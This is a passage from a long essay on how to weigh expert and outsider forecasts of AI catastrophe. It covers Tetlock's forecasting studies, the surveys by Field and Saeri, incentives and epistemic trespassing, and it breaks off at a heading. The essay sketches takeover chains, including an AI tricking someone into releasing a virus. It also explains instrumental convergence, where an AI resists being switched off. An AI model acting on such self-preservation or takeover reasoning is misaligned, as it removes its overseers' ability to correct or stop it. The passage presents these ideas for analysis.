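In Tetlock's study, the outsiders who matched the specialists were themselves professionals, forecasting outside their own subject. The Berkeley undergraduates he tested did much worse than the experts. People therefore go too far when they cite the study, as they often do, as proof that expertise is worthless, and Kahneman and Klein overstate the result when they say that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The study supports giving a thoughtful economist's forecast about AI nearly as much weight as a machine-learning researcher's, but it gives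 much less support to a casual reader's guess.

The experts may also have been better than their scores suggest. The economist Bryan Caplan points out that the questions were hard and that Tetlock offered only plausible answers, which helped guessers. The experts' public reputations also weren't at stake, because Tetlock had promised anonymity to get wary professionals to take part.

A later study is more favorable to specialists. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had also asked some forecasters for predictions 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he could score them. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude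 and the forecasters were rushed, and the team say they were surprised to find any results worth reporting.

If the difference is real, it may be because building a bomb requires materials and equipment that specialists know how to track, whereas a single revolution can move borders. Forecasting AI capabilities seems more like forecasting the bomb, since they depend partly on chips and money that people can count, but forecasting whether governments and companies would keep control of a powerful system seems more like forecasting borders. However, Tetlock had picked subjects that change slowly and have a long history, and neither is true of AGI. Scored forecasts about AI are a more direct test, though so far they cover only short periods.

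Forecasters' style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than their credentials did. Tetlock borrowed the terms "hedgehog", for someone who explains most things with one big idea, and "fox", for someone who draws on many ideas and doubts them all. Foxes did better, partly because they learned more from surprises. They changed their estimates by about 59% as much as probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. Readers can look for this in the AI debate by asking what a forecaster has changed their mind about. Yudkowsky's conviction that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone and LeCun's complete lack of worry both sound like hedgehog views.

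Foxes are more prone than other experts to overestimate the probability of scenarios they imagine in detail. Tetlock split the question of whether Canada would break up into many detailed scenarios and asked experts for the probability of each. Each expert's probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and among foxes it was 2.09. For the same reason, someone who has spent years working out ways that AI could take over may overestimate the total probability of a takeover, and someone who has spent years imagining how companies will fix each problem may overestimate the chance of safety.

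### Narayanan and Kapoor on extinction probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of extinction risk should have no place in government policy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, whereas someone who offers odds on a horse race does not, because people can ignore the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways a forecaster could supply that explanation.

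One way to estimate a risk is by induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of a reference class of similar drivers. The insurer has to choose which drivers count as similar, but that choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For human extinction from AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things in doubt.

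Experts can sometimes use a theory to predict events that have no precedent. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but they have seen thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can estimate how often a catastrophic one will come. AI researchers have no comparable theory. Some have estimated how much computing AGI would need by assuming that it would match the human brain, but that assumption is far less well supported than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't help predict whether people would keep control of AGI.

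That leaves personal judgement, for which Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, where AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Even among the AI experts, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, with no special evidence behind it.

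A good track record might justify trusting someone's judgement without an explanation, but skill at predicting elections would be no reason to believe a forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is just as far from anything forecasters have practised on. They add that ordinary scores show little about how well someone judges very unlikely events. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always states it, and the other does too, except that they say 1% whenever it is lower than that. Few questions fall in that range, and the difference in score on them is tiny. If each forecaster answers a separate set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, luck affects their scores far more than this difference does. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million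 forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead on one common scoring rule, and around a trillion on another.

They conclude that nobody could detect this error, but their numbers are so large partly because of how they set up the comparison. Suppose both forecasters answer the same thousand questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%. The accurate one expects about 5 of the events to happen, and the other expects 10. Counting the events would usually show who was right. A tournament of only rare events could therefore catch people who exaggerate small risks, although telling 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million would still take hundreds of thousands of questions. The problem about aliens is more serious, because skill at predicting rare floods wouldn't show skill at predicting AI.

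Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has correctly predicted when AI would pass various milestones has earned some trust about the next ones, but they complain that the milestones often mean little. For example, the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

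*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. It predicts that AI will change the economy over decades, because businesses and institutions adopt new methods much more slowly than researchers invent them. It therefore recommends resilience, meaning the ability to cope with many kinds of harm, over policies designed to keep superintelligence from appearing.

This is also a forecast, based on earlier technologies. Firms have often been slow to adopt inventions, so the forecast has better support than any estimate of extinction. But it holds only if AI continues to resemble those inventions, and Hinton worries that it won't once it is smarter than the people adopting it.

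### What a poor estimate is good for

A rough estimate can still be useful if a decision doesn't depend on the exact figure. In a comment on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, a doctoral researcher argued that people care about the probability of doom because of particular decisions, so they should first work out how high it would have to be to change each one. Suppose outside inspection of unreleased models would be justified if the risk of extinction this century were above 0.1%. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert disagree by a factor of eight, but both estimates are well above 0.1%, so either would justify inspections. Their disagreement would matter for a ban on training larger models if the ban were justified only above 2%.

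Narayanan and Kapoor worry that if extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, even a tiny made-up probability of it will justify almost any restriction. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that the smallest chance of eternal hell is reason enough to believe in God. Their objection is strong against drastic measures but very weak against those with few downsides.

Numbers also expose mistakes that words hide. If a risk stays the same from year to year, the risk over a longer period is:

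risk over T years = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)^T

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. People tend to guess far too low. If the risk per decade stayed constant, Hinton's 10% within ten years would become about 27% within thirty. Someone who gives 10% for both periods must think the danger will fall sharply after the first decade. A reader can ask why, which would not be possible if the forecaster had said only that the risk is "real" or "remote".

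Governments can't avoid judging a risk by refusing to estimate it. A government that does nothing about a danger is acting as if it were too unlikely, or too hard to reduce, to justify action. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. One reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that restrictions would raise it. The reader accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted those policies to help if the risk is high as well.

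The argument also counts against confident reassurance. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers estimating the risk from the number of people AI has killed so far. The result would probably be very low, but it would describe today's systems and not the future ones that worry people. No superintelligent machines have existed, so neither LeCun nor Hinton can use past cases to estimate how often such machines stay under control. Huang's zero covers only the years to 2030. A low figure is easier to defend over so short a period, but nobody has the evidence to put the risk at exactly zero.

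Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason not to move far towards anyone's extinction estimate because of who gave it, whether that is Hinton's 10% or LeCun's lack of concern. It also supports requiring governments to justify burdensome restrictions with reasons rather than a survey average. But it doesn't show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor list several ways forecasters might exaggerate the risk but deliberately leave out the ways forecasters might underestimate it, on the grounds that people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for making laws, but it doesn't help estimate how likely extinction is.

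In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, point out that AGI forecasters have no set of settled predictions to check their methods against. They argue that governments should prepare for early AGI without first agreeing on the odds, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan. Their report is only partly independent support for Narayanan and Kapoor, because they thank Narayanan for his comments. They also say that language models did most of the drafting and that people checked and revised it.

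### Who gains from fear and who gains from calm

People who have given up on judging an expert's knowledge often turn to the expert's motives. Burry and LeCun suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful. Coxon accuses the companies of understating the danger in public. According to International Business Times Australia, he wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Companies may have a motive to do this, since alarmed customers and politicians could cost them a great deal of revenue.

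Readers should respond very differently depending on which accusation they accept. Someone with a reason to exaggerate will often warn even if there is no danger, so their warning is weak evidence of danger, but their silence is strong evidence against it. Someone with a reason to play the danger down will seldom warn, so a warning from them is strong evidence that the danger is real. Suppose again that a reader starts with a 5% probability that the danger is real. The inputs below are invented.

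| Speaker's incentive | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | 5% becomes, after a warning | 5% becomes, after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To exaggerate | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| To play down | 0.3 | 0.1 | 13.6% | 3.9% |

Critics who dismiss a company's warnings as advertising and its reassurances as protecting sales are being inconsistent, unless they have some reason to think different incentives lie behind each. Sometimes they do, because talk of immensely powerful future systems may attract investors and recruits, while admitting that a current product has done harm invites lawsuits. Those incentives would be a reason to discount the company's most dramatic claims about future systems and its most reassuring claims about current products.

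Hubinger's statement partly fits this pattern. He said that present chatbots pose a low risk of extinction and that his worry is superintelligence. He might say this to promote Anthropic or because he believes it. But he also said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one, which someone trying to promote the company would be unlikely to say.

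Specialists may also exaggerate for reasons other than money. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues expected nuclear experts to overstate the spread of nuclear weapons because people like to believe their subject matters. According to CXO Advisory's summary, experts in the 2005 study overpredicted rare events more than outsiders did. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a similar bias in AI because many people enter the field believing it will change the world, which makes it easy to believe it could also end the world.

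But the AI field as a whole is more hopeful than the public. In 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, against 17% of American adults. On jobs, 73% of the experts and 23% of the public expected a benefit, according to PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing*. The magazine suggested that such optimism was to be expected from people in the field.

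Pew counted people as experts if their work or research related to AI and they had written for or presented at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024. These experts might know more than the public about what AI can do, but many of them would also lose income or standing if the public turned against it, and the survey can't separate that motive from their knowledge. The survey took place in 2024, so it doesn't reflect anything that has happened since. It also doesn't show that the experts think extinction is unlikely, because someone can expect AI to be good for the country on the whole and still see a 5% chance of disaster.

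The Pew results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI experts as a group profit from spreading fear. They fit better with a tendency among experts to overstate how much AI will matter, whether its effects are good or bad. A reader who suspects this tendency has more reason to discount an AI researcher's claim that AGI will transform everything by 2030 than the researcher's view on whether the change will be good or bad.

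### Giving something up

Courts and historians tend to believe people who speak against their own interest. Hinton was near the end of a long and successful career when he left Google, so he had less to lose by resigning than most of his colleagues did. Coxon is 27, and NDTV reported that he left Anthropic before his equity vested, giving up shares he would have owned had he stayed. In his resignation message he wrote that the fear inside the companies "is not a marketing stunt". Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly replied that this was correct.

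Even so, a single resignation is weak evidence of how great the danger is. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, and each has a 0.2% chance of resigning in alarm in a given year even if there is nothing to fear. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 98%. Newspapers will report the resignation but not mention the employees who stayed. The share of staff who leave, and what the rest believe, would be much more informative. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If true, that is better evidence than any single resignation, because senior staff tend to know more and usually have more money at stake. But Marks was giving his impression and had not done a survey.

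People who leave can also gain from it. A former insider with a frightening story may attract interviews, readers and job offers from organisations that share the fear. This means Hinton and Coxon lost less by leaving than the salary or shares they gave up, though it doesn't make them dishonest.

Outside forecasters don't have jobs at AI laboratories to lose. Sarma and colleagues think that organisations forecasting AGI should be independent of the companies whose future they predict, and that several institutions should share the work of checking the most influential models.

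### Commentators have customers too

Commentators who are independent of AI companies can still have interests of their own. Columnists need readers, podcasters need sponsors, and investors like Burry can profit from falling share prices if they have bet against the shares. Tetlock describes how such incentives affect television. A producer can invite an expert who is sure that Saudi Arabia will have a fundamentalist coup within a couple of years, or one who explains why the country will probably stay as it is, and the first makes better television. Tetlock says the confident pundits whom the media prefer are, on average, worse forecasters than the cautious ones. In his study, the most overconfident experts tended to be the most prominent in the media.

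The incentive to keep an audience affects both sides of the AI debate. "AI will kill us all" and "AI is a giant fraud" both draw larger audiences than "AI carries a risk that nobody can measure". A commentator who has built a following on either message would lose part of it by changing position. The same goes for academics who write for the public. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter is now called *AI as Normal Technology*, so it would be awkward for them to conclude that AI is not a normal technology.

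None of this proves a commentator wrong, just as Hubinger's salary doesn't prove him wrong. But a reader who discounts laboratory staff's views because they own shares should apply a similar discount to people who earn their living from subscriptions and speaking fees. Commentators who had told their audience something it didn't want to hear would be exceptions. A columnist who lost subscribers for taking AI risk seriously, after years of mocking it, would provide the same kind of evidence as Coxon's resignation.

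## The case for dividing the question among several fields

A forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe contains claims about computing, business, biology and government, and nobody is a specialist in all of them. People who hold the third position would split the forecast into parts and ask different specialists about each, instead of asking "AI experts" about the whole.

Ballantyne, the philosopher who wrote about epistemic trespassing, calls questions of this kind hybridized. *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, a commentary on his 2019 paper, defines a question as hybridized if the evidence needed to answer it, the skills needed to interpret that evidence, or both come from two or more fields. Its example is how best to move America's electricity grids to renewable energy, which takes engineering, climatology and more. An engineer who answers that question alone knows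 more than a layperson but is still trespassing.

The risk from AGI spans several fields, so anyone who puts a single number on it is partly an outsider, including Hinton, LeCun and Huang. A machine-learning researcher therefore can't dismiss an economist's estimate just because the economist has never trained a model, since the researcher has probably never studied how firms adopt technology.

### Five steps to a catastrophe

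Take the claim "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100", where a catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. One way it could come true involves five steps, and different specialists study each one.

| Step | Fields with relevant knowledge | Specialists who mostly lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: developers build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity | Machine learning, chip engineering, economics of investment | Virologists, political scientists |
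| Deployment: companies or governments give it access to important systems | Economics, business history, law | Machine-learning researchers |
| Goals: it pursues aims that conflict with people's | AI safety and machine learning, which dispute the territory | Economists, security analysts |
| Defences: it overpowers the people trying to stop it | Computer security, biology, military studies | Most machine-learning and AI safety researchers |
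| Institutions: governments and companies fail to respond in time | Political science, public administration, law | Machine-learning researchers, biologists |

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. Machine-learning researchers are the right people to judge that, but the conclusion is weak evidence about the systems of 2050 or 2100. Deployment is further from their expertise, as Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists suggests.

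A dispute about viruses shows how the fourth step divides specialists. Vesti.bg's *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?* reports that Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, finds it easy to imagine a much cleverer AI tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, compares the work to building with Lego without instructions, since the pieces don't assemble themselves. Xing is the better guide to how hard the laboratory work is for people. But Larsen is talking about an AI far cleverer than any virologist, and neither of them has experience with one.

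Yuval Levin, a conservative political thinker in Washington, thinks people who forecast doom don't understand institutions. Dagens PS's *AI kommer inte döda oss* describes a September 2026 article in which he compares them to the gifted technologists who promised to transform the American government at the start of Donald Trump's second term. The transformation didn't happen, and Levin calls their ideas about how people and agencies work simple-minded and wrong. He has a point, but if governments are as hard to change as the episode suggests, they may also be slow to respond to a dangerous AI, which would make the fifth step more likely.

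Each group of specialists can estimate the chance of its own step, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance of the whole chain. For example, hypothetical estimates of 90%, 80%, 30%, 30% and 50% give a result of about 3%.

The chain can't be more likely than its least likely step, so a specialist in one field can sometimes justify a low estimate alone, but never a high one. Someone who proved that AGI was impossible this century would not need to consult virologists. Ballantyne accepts this as a defence of trespassing if the evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the matter, but he adds that the trespasser must then explain why other people still disagree. LeCun's remark about the limits of today's AI falls well short of that standard.

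Anyone who gives a very high estimate needs to know about every step in this chain. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios. To get that figure from the chain, he would have to be at least 99.99% sure of each step, including how governments would behave. He could argue instead that there are many other routes to catastrophe, but then he would need to know about those too.

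### Machine-learning researchers or safety researchers?

Specialists disagree most about who has authority over the third step. Machine-learning researchers train the systems, so they seem the obvious people to ask about the goals that training produces. Safety researchers reply that this is their subject and that most machine-learning researchers have never studied it. Yampolskiy points out that a software developer isn't necessarily an expert on computer security.

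Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes that comparison and tries to find out how much of the safety literature AI experts know. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the 111 respondents were academics. The published averages imply that only seven or eight respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study.

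Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as protecting itself. An AI told to run a factory can't do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, whatever the factory makes. According to the body of the paper, 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. At least 37% must therefore have heard of it, so the abstract is wrong to report that only 21% had.

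Even so, 77% (78% in the abstract) agreed with the mild statement that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Respondents who knew less about AI safety tended to worry less. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, one of Field's terms for ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those who weren't. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence were also slightly less likely to think that people overstate the risks (a correlation of −0.23, where 0 means no link and −1 means a perfect negative one).

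Field calls the link strong, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Even that may come largely from the few safety researchers. When asked on a five-point scale whether people overstate the risks, the safety researchers averaged 1.57 and the academics 3.27. The safety researchers probably all know instrumental convergence well. If so, a rough calculation suggests that the gap between them and everyone else would produce a correlation of around −0.2, even with no link among the other respondents.

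Field thinks ignorance probably explains much of the lack of concern. Someone who has never heard the argument about the factory may assume that an off switch solves the problem, and may become more worried after learning why it might not.

But people who are already worried may be more likely to read about safety. Suppose one graduate student in ten arrives worried about AI, and that worried students are 20 times as likely as the others to go into safety research. About 69% of safety researchers would then be worried, even if reading about safety had never changed anyone's mind.

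The survey also offers some support to the opposite camp, since the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning itself. That might explain their alarm, in the same way that unfamiliarity with safety research can explain why other respondents are calm.

In an experiment, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings, and the fourth was a news story about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. None changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. This counts a little against the idea that ignorance is the main cause. But the readings took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got past them, roughly 22 per reading, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

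A better study would recruit several hundred machine-learning researchers who don't know the safety literature, and pay them enough that the uninterested also take part. A random half would spend twenty hours reading the main safety papers and the best criticisms of them, while the other half spent the same time on an unrelated subject. If the first group were more worried than the second six months later, that would show that reading the literature raises concern. If the groups didn't differ, and people who choose to read the literature were already worried before they did, selection would better explain why its readers are worried.

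A safety fellowship with too many good applicants could run a cheaper version. It would choose among them by lottery and survey both the winners and the losers, although all of them would already be interested in the subject. Neither design could show that the concern is justified, because a good course can also persuade people of something false.

Theologians present the same problem. They know more than anyone else about the arguments for God's existence, but believers are also much more likely to take up theology. An atheist can trust theologians to explain what an argument claims and how its defenders answer objections, without taking the fact that most of them believe as strong evidence that God exists. Ignoring those explanations is a mistake. The commentary on Ballantyne cites the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser who argues against straw men because he doesn't know the philosophy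 of religion well enough.

Safety researchers deserve similar treatment to theologians. They know the arguments for danger and which replies have failed, but the fact that most of them are worried is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to enter the field. Unlike theologians, they can test some of their ideas on existing models. Selection also affects machine-learning researchers, since a person who expects AI to kill everyone is less likely to spend a career improving it.

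Which group to trust more on goals depends on how closely future systems will resemble present ones. Field uses the researcher Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical one, which uses thought experiments about very advanced systems. Experience training models should count for more when predicting AI that companies build with current methods in the next couple of years. That experience may not carry over to systems far beyond today's, but nobody has been able to check the thought experiments either.

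### Who counts as an expert in practice

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, largely let the experts they surveyed decide what they were expert in. They used the Delphi method, in which researchers question panel members anonymously, show them one another's answers and reasons, and let them revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous member to sway the rest, and repeating the questions clears up disagreements that arose only because members understood a question differently. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

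This study defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge or experience of identifying, assessing or dealing with harms from AI. Members needed either two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory, a policy think tank or a government AI agency, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they included risk managers from financial firms, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and national policymakers. Many of them would not have qualified for Field's survey, which required training or experience in machine learning.

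Panel members estimated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. This follows Ballantyne's advice better than most surveys do. But it relies on people to judge their own expertise, and some members had volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues accept that worried people may be more likely to volunteer, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

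The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations took no further precautions. The average estimate for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%. These figures are not comparable with Hinton's, because a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or just $100 billion in financial losses.

All the members, whatever their specialism, also chose three top concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI came eighth in that vote but twentieth in the severity ratings by people who claimed to know about it. The two questions were different, so this doesn't prove that outsiders exaggerate the problem, though we would expect this result if they did.

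The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet used a much looser standard in November 2026, when it polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts. It asked how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparably serious and permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest answers, 60 to 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said too little is known to estimate it.

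A job title doesn't show what someone has studied, so the three professors may know about AI risk even though none of the five steps obviously belongs to mathematics. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers, recalls in *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"* that he has been blogging since 2011 on subjects that include AI risk, and that he gave it a chapter in a 2016 book. Omni doesn't name the three professors, but if they have a similar history, they may know more about AI safety than most of the people in Field's survey. As colleagues at one university, though, they may not have reached their figures independently.

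Fredrik Heintz, a professor of computer science at Linköping University, has a more relevant title and a much calmer view. He told Swedish television that the threat to humanity was low but he couldn't rule it out, according to Dagens PS's *Svensk professor om AI-risken*. He also expects AI to improve more slowly than it has lately. His field gives him some authority on the pace of progress, but not on whether governments could contain a system that became dangerous.

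### The trouble with multiplying

Somebody has to combine the specialists' answers, and simply multiplying them can make the risk look far too small. Suppose the AI of 2100 is equally likely to be slightly cleverer than people or vastly cleverer. Each of the last three steps (goals, defences and institutions) has an 80% chance of going wrong if the AI is vastly cleverer, and a 10% chance if it is only slightly cleverer. Specialists in safety, security and politics, asked separately, would each correctly answer 45%, and multiplying those answers gives about 9%. The real chance that all three go wrong is about 26%, because a vastly cleverer AI makes all of them likely at once.

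Asking each specialist to assume that the earlier steps have happened would fix the arithmetic, but it would again take them outside their experience. A security analyst who knows how to defend a network against human hackers can only guess about an attacker smarter than all of them, just as Xing could only guess about a virus designed by Larsen's imagined AI.

The chain also leaves out other routes to disaster. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, warns that using models like today's to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. Such a failure would not require a superhuman AI or one with its own goals. In the same article, Bengio worries about the concentration of power, and a perfectly obedient AI could help a dictator take control permanently. The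 chance of each route must be added to that of the original chain, after allowing for overlap. Saeri and colleagues divided the subject into 24 risks but concede that some catastrophic scenarios don't fit neatly into any of them.

Adding up the risks from different routes to catastrophe can overstate the total. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same underlying cause set off all of them or none, that chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask their panel for this combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one, because the catastrophes are probably correlated.

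How someone divides the question can also raise or lower the answer. Ten steps with an 80% chance each come to 11%, and a sceptic who adds five more at the same odds brings that below 4%. People seldom give any single step 99%, even when it would follow almost automatically from the one before. A worried person can raise the total just as easily by thinking of more routes to the same outcome.

So somebody still has to choose the steps, judge how much they depend on one another and look for missing routes. Engineers do this for nuclear reactors, but they have records of how often pumps and valves fail, and no profession has anything similar for AGI. Ballantyne recommends that specialists from different fields work on hybridized questions together. A virologist and a safety researcher who did this might notice that their estimates depend on the same assumption about how clever the AI is, which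 neither would discover by filling in a form alone. They would still have to agree on a final figure, which would take both of them outside their fields.

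## The case for outsiders judging the arguments themselves

People who hold the fourth position think an informed outsider may as well try to estimate the whole risk, since nobody can do so from within one field. They would let a reader weigh the arguments directly and sometimes decide that the specialists are wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did this when he doubted the promises of early AI researchers, and he was largely right. But cranks also believe they have seen what the experts missed, so the position needs a way to tell when an outsider has a good chance of being right.

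### Do the experts gain anything by being right?

Yudkowsky would look at the experts' incentives. His *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, uses share prices as the example of a judgement nobody should expect to beat. Investment firms hire people with physics doctorates to find mispriced shares, they soon learn whether they were right, and anyone who finds an error can get rich by correcting it. An amateur who thinks he can predict a 5% move in Microsoft's shares over the next two months is almost certainly fooling himself.

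A central bank, by contrast, can keep making the same mistake for a long time. Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan had for years created too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars in lost growth. Its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew. An outsider who noticed the mistake couldn't correct it, and couldn't profit from it because share prices already reflected the Bank's bad policy. Yudkowsky therefore saw nothing arrogant in trusting bloggers who criticised the Bank, such as the economist Scott Sumner.

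Yudkowsky calls a system inadequate if an observer can see how it could get more of something valuable from the same resources. *notes on inadequate equilibria* (2017) gives the example of schools, which could teach much more in the same time if incentives didn't block improvement and competition. He traces such failures to three causes: decisions by people who don't benefit from making them well, information that some people have and others lack, and arrangements that nobody can improve by changing course alone.

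Predicting AGI is much more like central banking than share trading. Nobody earns much today by correctly forecasting that AGI will arrive in 2045, and nobody could collect on a bet that AI would kill everyone. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, specialists' estimates of extinction risk deserve less deference than he gives share prices. But weak incentives allow errors in either direction, so a reader needs a separate argument to conclude that the specialists are too calm or too worried.

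The theory is also better at explaining bad decisions than bad beliefs. In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that many experts may know a critic is right and still be unable to act on it. The outsider then disagrees with the institution but not with those experts. This was partly true of Japan, since Yudkowsky found while writing the chapter that Nobel laureates had also criticised the Bank of Japan. For AI, the argument gives more reason to distrust a company's decision to release a model than its researchers' beliefs about the danger.

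Yudkowsky thought events had proved him right about Japan. He wrote that the economy had been shrinking and immediately grew by 2.3% when the Bank of Japan began creating far more money in 2013. Aaronson's review repeated the story as something that "actually happened". Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and found that Japan's output had not been falling, apart from the drop in the Great Recession. It grew by about 2% in 2013, with no clear change in the trend afterwards. Inflation also stayed low for years despite the Bank's 2% target, so the episode was a poor test of a really loose policy. Barnett objects that Yudkowsky used the case to show that he could know better than experts, and got a basic fact about it wrong. He doesn't think the Bank was wrong to create more money.

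Yudkowsky could cheaply test the idea in his other main example, but nobody can cheaply test whether people would keep control of superhuman AI. His wife had severe winter depression, which a light box hadn't helped but a stay in sunny Chile had. He found no published study of using far more light, so he hung 130 LED bulbs in their home for about $600, and over the next two winters she mostly recovered. One patient proves little, but being wrong would have cost him only $600.

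He also reports some failures. He endorsed a contrarian theory of obesity that he now thinks was badly wrong, and he lost a bet about AI, his own subject, to a friend who expected faster progress on certain measures.

### Expert opinion as one input

John Halstead makes a milder case for using one's own judgement in *Deference for Bayesians* (2021). He argues that many experts rely too heavily on published studies and too little on theory, common sense and evidence from neighbouring fields. A Bayesian, who starts with a probability and revises it as evidence comes in, should trust experts on what the studies found and then combine that with everything else.

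Early in the covid pandemic, leading health bodies doubted that masks worked, partly because studies had found no effect. But everyone agreed that the virus travelled in droplets from the mouth and nose, which is a strong reason to expect a barrier to help. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that masks help, and that a small study would find no effect 60% of the time if they do and 95% of the time if they don't. After one such study finds no effect, the reader should still be about 92% sure that masks help.

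A commenter replied that the World Health Organization had advised infected people to wear masks, and that the media had shortened its advice to "masks don't work". Many people who thought they were rejecting the experts' advice were rejecting the media's inaccurate summary of it.

Halstead's method works best where a well-tested theory supports the reader's starting probability, as the germ theory of disease does for masks. No comparable theory predicts what a superhuman AI would do, so a reader who starts at 5% and one who starts at 50% have no agreed way to decide whose starting point is wrong.

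He applies the same reasoning to the minimum wage. Raising the price of something usually reduces demand for it, so he thinks economists who doubt that minimum wages reduce employment have let mixed studies outweigh a sound principle. Lewis draws the opposite lesson from the same dispute in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He argues that economists know first-year economics, so if many of them still reject the textbook argument, they probably know something the outsider doesn't.

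Lewis's position is the stronger one, but his reply assumes that the experts know the argument in question, which isn't a safe assumption with AI. Most of the AI experts in Field's survey had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the argument about the off switch. An outsider who has studied that argument may know more about it than many machine-learning researchers do. Specialists in AI safety certainly know it, though, so the outsider can't assume that they have overlooked an obvious objection.

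### Why most outsiders might do better to defer

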